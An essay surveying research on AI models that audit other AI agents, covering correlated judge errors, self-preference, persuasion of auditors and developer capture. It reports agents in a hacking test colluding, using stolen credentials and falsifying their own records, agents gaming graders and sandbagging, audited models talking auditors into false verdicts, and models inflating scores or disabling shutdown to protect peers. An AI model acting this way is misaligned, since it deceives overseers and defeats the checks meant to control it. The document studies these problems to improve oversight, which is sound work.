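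These results look much better than Kohli's partly because the task is easier, since a description usually either states a colour or does not. The 95.0% is also somewhat generous because people did not check most of the labels. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label automatically if the panel agreed with the program that had generated it. The 100 unanimous verdicts came from these accepted cases, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. When the effective number of votes is low, a panel's size is a poor reason to trust it, and a model optimised against the panel could exploit errors that its members share.

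Adding another kind of evidence helps less than it could if it counts as only one vote. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven AI judges voted on whether pieces of code were correct, and the result of running a fifth of the code's tests then replaced one of the votes. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split 4 to 3. On these close votes, 16% of the total, the test result raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The gain was zero on the remaining votes, where the panel had made 370 of its 569 errors.

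The test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the panel that included it as a vote. This comparison is biased towards the test, because the full set of tests also defined which code was correct. But it suggests that strong evidence from outside the panel should be able to overrule the majority.

### Auditors from different developers

A common remedy for correlated errors is to choose an auditor from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether a fixed set of claims was true. To compare families, they used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it treats a claim as true.

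With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise came from two models that were less accurate than average and, as the only members of their families, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

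The benefit was so small because, according to the formula, about half of the false agreement was overlap that chance alone would produce given the models' error rates, and changing families doesn't reduce that half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator's choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

Other studies give more support to using different models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own work. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. But one company's models can belong to several families in this study, which counts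 Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families and also separates a model's versions before and after its final training.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) examines models that check their own answers. Six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written each one. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after correcting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding which model wrote an answer therefore does not remove the problem.

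*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to rule enforcement. LLM judges read a research report or a coding agent's log and decided whether it met one specific requirement, with human labels as the ground truth. Some of the requirements were rules for the agent. In one simplified example, an agent has secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but cites the rule as its reason. The judge sees the refusal and passes the agent, although the agent has disclosed the hidden instruction.

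Peng and colleagues conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable. They found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

However, the overlap is low partly because the three judges made few errors. They were right about 93% of the time on reports and 87% on logs. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors that either model made, independent judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on logs. The measured overlaps correspond to an error correlation of a little over 0.2, not far from the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between model families. The two studies differ less in their findings than in whether they present a correlation of that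 size as reassuring.

Recent models with a different design also share errors with LLM judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the 84 cases in which Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, they repeated that answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 95% of the time. Confident errors are an extreme sample, but across all of Jev's errors, the repeat rate still exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets of graded ratings. The effect was weaker for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, with 87% of its confident errors repeated,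 compared with 48% expected.

The evidence supports not using a model to audit itself or a closely related model. Coming from a different developer is weak evidence that an auditor's errors will be independent of the audited model's. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scarinci and colleagues found that three judges from three model families were right only slightly more often than one model with three prompts (91.8% versus 89.9%). An operator would do better to measure each candidate auditor's accuracy, and the errors it shares with the audited model, on cases like those it will judge.

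Changing the method of checking may also help, though the measured gains are modest. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examines AI systems that translate a description of what a program should do into a precise logical specification. When two translations were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% of the time if they used different ones. On a second set of problems, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

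None of these studies measured how often an agent breaks a rule and its auditor makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice tests, and Kohli used judgements about sentences, mostly with models that have since been replaced. Gorbett and colleagues used claims that neither model had written, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges the other's output. Peng and colleagues compared judges with each other, not with the agents whose logs the judges read.

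The formula also fits violations caused by misunderstanding better than it fits others. If an agent uploads customer data because it misreads a rule, an auditor can misread the rule in the same way. But an agent that rewrites its own grading function to get a perfect score may not have misunderstood anything. Whether an auditor catches that depends on its ability to recognise the trick, which tests such as METR's measure directly.

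### Finding shared errors without ground truth

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, which an operator rarely knows for live cases. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution, the consistency floor. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two separately. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 but, when asked separately, also agrees that 61 is the greater number, one of its answers must be wrong, which is clear without checking the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens, and false agreement cannot be lower.

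Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, and they can't be distinguished from correct answers without ground truth.

The share of errors that the floor exposes depends on the models. Some models accept almost any claim, so they contradict themselves often and the floor exposes most of their shared errors. After correcting for this tendency, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor certified 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%. A model trained to give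 consistent answers would rarely contradict itself, so its floor would be close to zero no matter how many errors it shared.

An operator could check an auditor for errors by asking it separately whether an agent complied with a rule and whether the agent broke it. This check works only if exactly one of the two can be true. If the rule is too vague to make clear whether the agent complied, a yes to both questions may reflect a problem with the rule rather than an error by the auditor.

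Disagreement between auditors also gives some information without ground truth. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole sets of verdicts. The method checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet a required standard. If none would, at least one judge falls short, although the method cannot tell which. The method assumes that a correct answer exists, and it raises no alarm when the judges agree on everything, because their verdicts could all be correct.

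### Why models make the same mistakes

Models seem to share errors only partly because some cases are hard for all of them. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that this difficulty is why changing model families helped so little. But when Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and at most about a third with finer groups and other datasets. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

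Similar training may also explain why models share errors. Developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar methods, and some train their models on the output of other companies' models. Perplexity's Decider, for example, was trained partly on examples labelled by a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that later repeated Decider's errors. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more capable models to be more similar was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. They also found that a different internal architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would require making one model less similar to the others without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

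Shared errors may also come from the rule itself. If its text leaves out a convention that the human graders know, every model that reads it can make the same mistake, even if the models share no training data. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the human raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models received rewritten criteria. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on cases with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. But unclear cases do not explain all shared errors, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes when Kohli looked only at sentence pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed.

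Rao and Callison-Burch suggest experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. In one, untrained people get exactly the text that the models received. If they make the same mistakes as the models, the text is probably missing something. In another, the models get worked examples of each grade. If the shared errors then disappear, a missing convention is a likely cause. If the errors persist, shared training becomes more plausible.

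An operator could use the answer to decide what to fix. If the models in the opening example pass the upload because the rule never defines "outside", listing the approved services in the rule might correct both the agent and its auditor. If they pass it because of something they learned in training, a clearer rule may not be enough, and the operator would need a check that doesn't rely on a model to interpret the log, such as a network filter that blocks uploads to unapproved addresses.

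## Auditors that accept the audited system's own account

An auditor model judges an agent from its log, and the agent wrote much of that log. Some of the log comes from the agent's surroundings, such as the output of a command or the contents of a web page. The rest is the agent's own reasoning, its descriptions of its changes and its final summary. An auditor that relies on the agent's text accepts the agent's claims without checking them against the rest of the log.

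*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents and notes that the audited system usually generates the evidence the auditor relies on. The agent, its provider or its host could alter that evidence, so even an auditor with privileged access may not be able to establish what happened.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much an agent's stated reasoning affects judgments of its work. The researchers took 800 logs of agents working on websites and rewrote only the reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then judged whether the agents had completed their tasks. The judges accepted many more failed runs after the rewriting. In one such run, an agent that needed a hotel room from March 30 clicked on March 31. The judge caught the mistake in the original log, but passed the run after the researchers changed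 the reasoning to claim that the agent had chosen the right date. False claims of progress misled the judges more than a confident tone did, and a judge's accuracy on the original logs poorly predicted how easily it could be misled.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of manipulation, but the share of successful runs that one judge recognised then fell by 13 percentage points, probably because actions are hard to interpret without an explanation. Both remedies seem to have made the judges stricter but no better at telling real success from claimed success. In METR's 2025 tests, hiding an agent's reasoning also made sandbagging harder to detect. An auditor therefore needs the agent's account, but has to check it against the rest of the log. The accounts in the study were deliberately rewritten to mislead, so it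 does not measure how often agents write misleading accounts themselves.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the problem in a real audit. Two METR researchers carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant them to work in isolation. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did so more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

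OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

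METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its decisions during drafting and redaction were affected by the worry that the experience might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again.

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, partly because the first sets of records were incomplete. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's run. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

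OpenAI provided many more transcripts for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. Without the first check, the team might have drawn its conclusions from less than a third of the evidence.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read them. The team of three therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of further agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. The researchers did not have time to read and use much of the analysis for three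 of these behaviours.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which METR later found in about 7% of the transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. Spot checks were hard because a short excerpt often made little sense without the surrounding log. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

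### The stolen credentials

According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was auditing without questioning it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and had given the change an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive.

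The researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where other agents had given that approval. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. The second review made the audit worse because the reviewer also accepted the attackers' idea of who could give permission.

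METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied or had understated the deception on purpose, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysis agents, and had joined in activity they knew to be out of bounds. METR also worried that reading about agents colluding might make the analysis agents more likely to collude.

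This doubt affects some findings more than others. The researchers could check their reconstructed timeline against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. But the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from people came from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. An auditor that interpreted the transcripts too charitably would have reached the same conclusion even if agents had reasoned this way often.

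The agents' own words could also incriminate them. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Such an admission is useful evidence, and deserves much more trust than an agent's claim that it had permission, because the agent had no apparent reason to invent it.

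Despite these problems, METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute given the volume of text. With so little human time, it makes sense for people to first check the findings that excuse the audited agents, since a sympathetic auditor is most likely to get those wrong.

### Letting the audited model reply

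In the METR investigation, the attackers' transcripts influenced the auditors even though the attackers could not reply to the auditors. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a May 2026 experiment in which Rohit Krishnan tested what happens when the audited model can reply. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents describing an AI model's performance and limits). In every case, the audited model had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy.

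The audited model presented its decision and evidence, and the auditor model reached a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the audited model then replied before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence acceptable under the policy.

In the model-card example, the audited model proposed certifying another AI model that had passed the overall performance threshold but did badly for some small-business customers. Under the policy, this weakness counted against certification unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. When the auditor objected, the audited model conceded that its evidence was incomplete but argued that certification would be reasonable if the company disclosed the weakness and did follow-up testing. In one in eight cases, the auditor then changed its verdict to compliant. Krishnan calls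 this "caveat laundering": an unmet requirement is restated as a caveat, which sounds careful but in effect permits the certification.

Krishnan counted a case as persuasion-induced false compliance only if the auditor was suspicious at first, received no new evidence and still ended with a verdict of compliant, with or without caveats. This happened in 12% of the cases where the audited model replied to the auditor, and in none of the 25 cases without a reply. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to treat confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as evidence. The remaining failures all concerned model cards, and occurred especially when the audited model could see the auditor's full reasoning and so address its exact doubt.

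This was a small, informal study. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would still produce no false verdicts of compliance about 4% of the time. Strange Loop Canon does not name the models or give the number of cases used to calculate the reported rates of 12% and 4%. Compliance was the wrong verdict in every case, so an auditor that never changed its verdict would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the reminder would also make auditors reject good replies.

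### Larger experiments on persuasion

Other experiments support the finding that wording can sway AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to grade mathematical solutions with deliberate errors. They added persuasive sentences irrelevant to the mathematics, such as flattery, claims of expert approval and claims that the judge had supported similar reasoning before. Scores rose by up to 8%, and telling the judges to resist persuasion did not remove the effect. On the 0-to-5 scale, the largest rise was about 0.3 points, which would rarely turn a clear failure into a pass but could change the verdict in a borderline case.

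*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) measured both good and bad changes of answer. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then received a conflicting answer from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the conflicting answer was correct. The table shows the average results for three kinds of reply, and for a version in which the model compared both answers side by side.

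| How the model saw the other answer | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reply giving only the answer | 16% | 32% |
| Formal reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Casual reply, such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |

The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they were responding partly to the merits. But a bare, casual assertion swayed them more than a full argument. After a formal reply with full reasoning, GPT-4.1 abandoned 24% of its right answers, while Llama 3.3 abandoned 80%.

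These rates are much higher than Krishnan's 12%, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The models in both larger studies are also now old, and neither study involved an agent defending its own conduct. The two studies show that persuasion can affect AI judges, but not how often it would affect a current auditor.

### Changing a verdict only on new evidence

Krishnan suggests a rule to limit persuasion. If the auditor objects that a requirement is unsupported, it may change its verdict to compliant only if the audited model supplies acceptable evidence that the requirement is met, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why.

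In the earlier example, an agent uploads a customer list to an online spreadsheet service despite a ban on sending customer data outside the company. Suppose the auditor now objects because nothing shows that the company had approved the service. If the agent replies that the upload was urgent and low-risk, and that it will ask for approval later, it has given no new evidence, so the objection stands. If it produces an approval that the security team issued before the upload, the auditor can accept that approval. The auditor's rule works well in both cases.

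Suppose the agent replies that the customers on the list are fictional, which the start of the log shows but the auditor overlooked. The reply is correct and should settle the matter, but it contains no new evidence, so a strict rule requiring new evidence would preserve the false alarm. Krishnan raises the same problem, noting that sound reasoning about known facts can justify a change of mind and that it may be unclear what counts as new.

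The exception would let the auditor correct its mistake by explaining that fictional customers need no approved service. But an auditor that found the plea of urgency convincing could use the same exception. The rule also depends on what counts as new evidence. In the case of the stolen credentials, approval from "the board" could have passed. A stricter version would accept an approval only if it came from someone with the authority to give it and the auditor could confirm it in a record that the audited agent cannot edit.

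Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how often the auditor's first objections are right. Kim and Khashabi's challenges contained arguments but no new evidence, so a strict rule would have prevented every change of mind, good or bad. Suppose an auditor makes 100 objections, the audited model answers each with full reasoning, and the auditor changes its mind at the rates in the table. If 80 of the objections are correct, the auditor wrongly drops 36 of them and rightly drops 13 of the other 20, so the rule would prevent more mistakes than it caused.

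OpenTools reported that 40% of the flags raised by Hall and Thompson's auditors were correct. If only 40 of 100 objections are correct, the auditor wrongly drops 18 objections and rightly drops 40. The rule would then catch 18 more real violations but add 40 false alarms. These two numbers would be equal if about 60% of objections were correct. When violations are rare, most objections are likely to be false alarms, and the rule would mainly preserve those. An operator might still accept this if a missed violation could do serious damage.

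Telling an auditor to follow the rule may not be enough, because it can list the relevant evidence and still reach a verdict that does not follow from it. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, they had usually listed items on both sides, though two openly available models had done so in only 47% and 35% of these cases.

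A simple program outside the auditor could enforce part of the rule by sending a case to a person whenever the verdict changed to compliant and the reply contained no new record. The agent with the fictional customers would still get its correction, but a person would have to spend a few minutes on the case. If there were too many such cases, the operator could first show the objection and the reply side by side to a fresh copy of the auditor, without saying which one the auditor wrote. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, comparing answers side by side gave the largest net gain in accuracy, although the models still abandoned 31% of their right answers.

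## Auditors built, chosen or paid for by the audited developer

An auditor model that nobody can talk out of a correct verdict may still produce unreliable findings if the audited developer controls it. Economists have long studied this problem in public agencies, where it is usually called regulatory capture. An agency that should serve the public comes to serve the firms it supervises. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation they are subject to and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because inspectors may hope for jobs in the industry or rely on its firms for information they can't get elsewhere.

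A developer can influence an AI auditor in four ways. The auditor model may be too lenient towards the developer's other models because it resembles them. The developer may change, restrict or withdraw the model that the auditor uses. It may select and pay the auditor. A regulator may also come to depend on the developer's products for its own work. The first is a flaw in the auditor's judgement, but the other three can distort findings even if the auditor model is fair.

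### Judges that favour their own output

Research on this leniency largely starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries and could often tell them apart from those written by people or other models. Training models to recognise their own writing better made the preference stronger.

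Current models still show the preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it, out of a possible seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis in METR's investigation of OpenAI.

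Comparing judges on the same answer matters because a model that writes the best answers should rank itself first. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it top, so its bias was only 0.97 positions. Naming the author of each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 positions, which suggests that the judges respond to style or content rather than the label. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, so their figures measure how far each judge departs from the other judges, not necessarily how far it departs from the truth.

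An auditor usually decides whether a rule was broken rather than ranking answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested such verdicts on requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. Among the cases where a model had failed a requirement, they counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

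On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, most judges clearly favoured themselves, with ratios of 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. But an operator who saw only the 97% would not suspect that the remaining errors fell so heavily on GPT-5's own work.

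A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues also examined medical conversations, where they had to use a panel's verdicts as ground truth. In these conversations, judges were especially lenient towards themselves on criteria describing something a response should not do. This is worrying for enforcement because many rules are prohibitions.

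### Favouritism and shared error

An auditor that wrongly passes a related model's work may favour that work, or may make the same mistake. For example, a model that misreads a programming task will misread it again when checking its own faulty code, and so predict that the code will pass.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control to separate self-preference from poor judging. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured the probability that it would choose its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as readily, it was bad at judging the question and was not favouring itself.

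In one test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer with a probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared in the control. After accounting for the control, half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

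This is good reason to distrust large figures from older studies, but it does not settle the matter for current models, because Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older ones, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The remaining difference is also not purely favouritism, because another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake, which the judge can see more easily than its own. The same doubt applies to GPT-5's ratio of 20. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the ratio, which might arise because GPT-5 misunderstands something when writing the code and repeats the misunderstanding when judging it.

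A cleaner test keeps the judge and the action the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code changes and computer actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as if a user had submitted it, or as something the model had just done. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own, and in one setting this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

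Models were also worse at telling correct code changes from incorrect ones when they rated a change in the same response that produced it. They rated a correct change above an incorrect one 89% of the time, compared with 99% in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the change had little effect. An operator can therefore avoid much of this problem by running the auditor in a separate conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had generated itself, so a test with ready-made examples can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is.

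### Leniency towards models from the same family

Developers that audit their own agents can easily avoid using the identical model, and are more likely to use a related one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of openly available models and never having a judge rate its own text. Judges from the Qwen family gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while judges from the other families gave the same answers 54.4%. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The advantage did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers people thought were better, although the two people whose judgments they used agreed on only two thirds of the cases.

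Familiarity may explain part of the advantage. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each word fragment about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiarity was the cause.

The models in that study are old, but *CAREBench* (2026) found something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in a task closer to auditing. The models judged whether responses about child safety were acceptable. They were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own model family, after correction for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses.

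AI judges are not always lenient towards systems from their own developer. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study, compared five AI judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than the voters did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's systems less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

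Based on these studies, AI judges are probably modestly lenient towards related models, though the amount varies widely between judges. A shift of a few percentage points would not hide an agent that deletes a database, but it could decide borderline cases. In addition to this leniency, models from the same company tend to give the same wrong answers slightly more often.

Some audits concern the developer's own conduct, such as how it handled an incident. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own company's controversies more favourably than other models did, relative to how they described other companies' controversies. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. On a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, xAI's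 models scored 0.15. The models discussed news stories and did not decide whether anyone had broken a rule, so the study is better evidence of bias in AI-written summaries of a developer's record than of bias in verdicts.

### Models that protect other models

More alarmingly, an auditor model might deliberately shield the model it audits. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes acted to protect another model. In the tests, as Kahn (2026) describes them in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a model at a fictional company had to evaluate another model or manage its files, and doing so faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent the shutdown. It only read documents about its past dealings with the other model.

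Some evaluators raised the other model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct. In some cases a model falsified the scores only when it believed no one was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

In the most striking result, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism 99.7% of the time for a model it had worked well with, but this is weak evidence of how often an auditor would falsify a verdict. The researchers also designed the scenarios so that an honest evaluation would have drastic consequences, which routine audits rarely have. An operator could reduce the risk by not telling the auditor about the audited model's history or what will happen to it. Choosing an auditor from another company might not help, because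 the evaluators learned about a shared history, not a shared developer.

Other evidence suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling the agents to expect an auditor made little difference. Their job was to report on the work, not to audit the peer, so silence was less serious than a false verdict would be. Still, an operator who wants an auditor to report cheating has reason to test whether it does.

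### Developers that control the auditor model

Many outside auditors use models they don't own. They send logs to a developer's servers and receive verdicts, so the developer can change the model while the rest of the audit stays the same. If an update reduced the model's recall from 80% to 60%, for example, it would flag a quarter fewer real violations, and the audited agents would seem to behave better. The developer might cause this unintentionally while trying to make the model faster or more likely to refuse requests involving hacking, like the two Claude models that refused to label METR's logs.

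Developers have also withdrawn access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms of use that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is reassuring, but Anthropic set its scope. An auditor that depends on a competitor's model, or on the audited developer's own, needs a contract that guarantees access to a fixed version for the length of the audit.

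Switching to another model at short notice is not a safe alternative. Han and Kim ranked nine AI systems using each of five judges, and the correlation with the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Changing auditors mid-audit could therefore change the findings as much as a change in the agents' behaviour would. Keeping a private copy of an openly available model avoids both problems, because nobody can update or withdraw the copy, but that model may be a weaker auditor.

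### Choosing and paying the auditor

Because judges differ in these ways, a developer that can pick its auditor can influence the result. It could try several auditor models or auditing firms and keep the one with the most favourable findings. The published result would then be biased even if every auditor were honest.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must submit pollution audits by private firms. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe their two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated some of the auditors'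 measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also received more money for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

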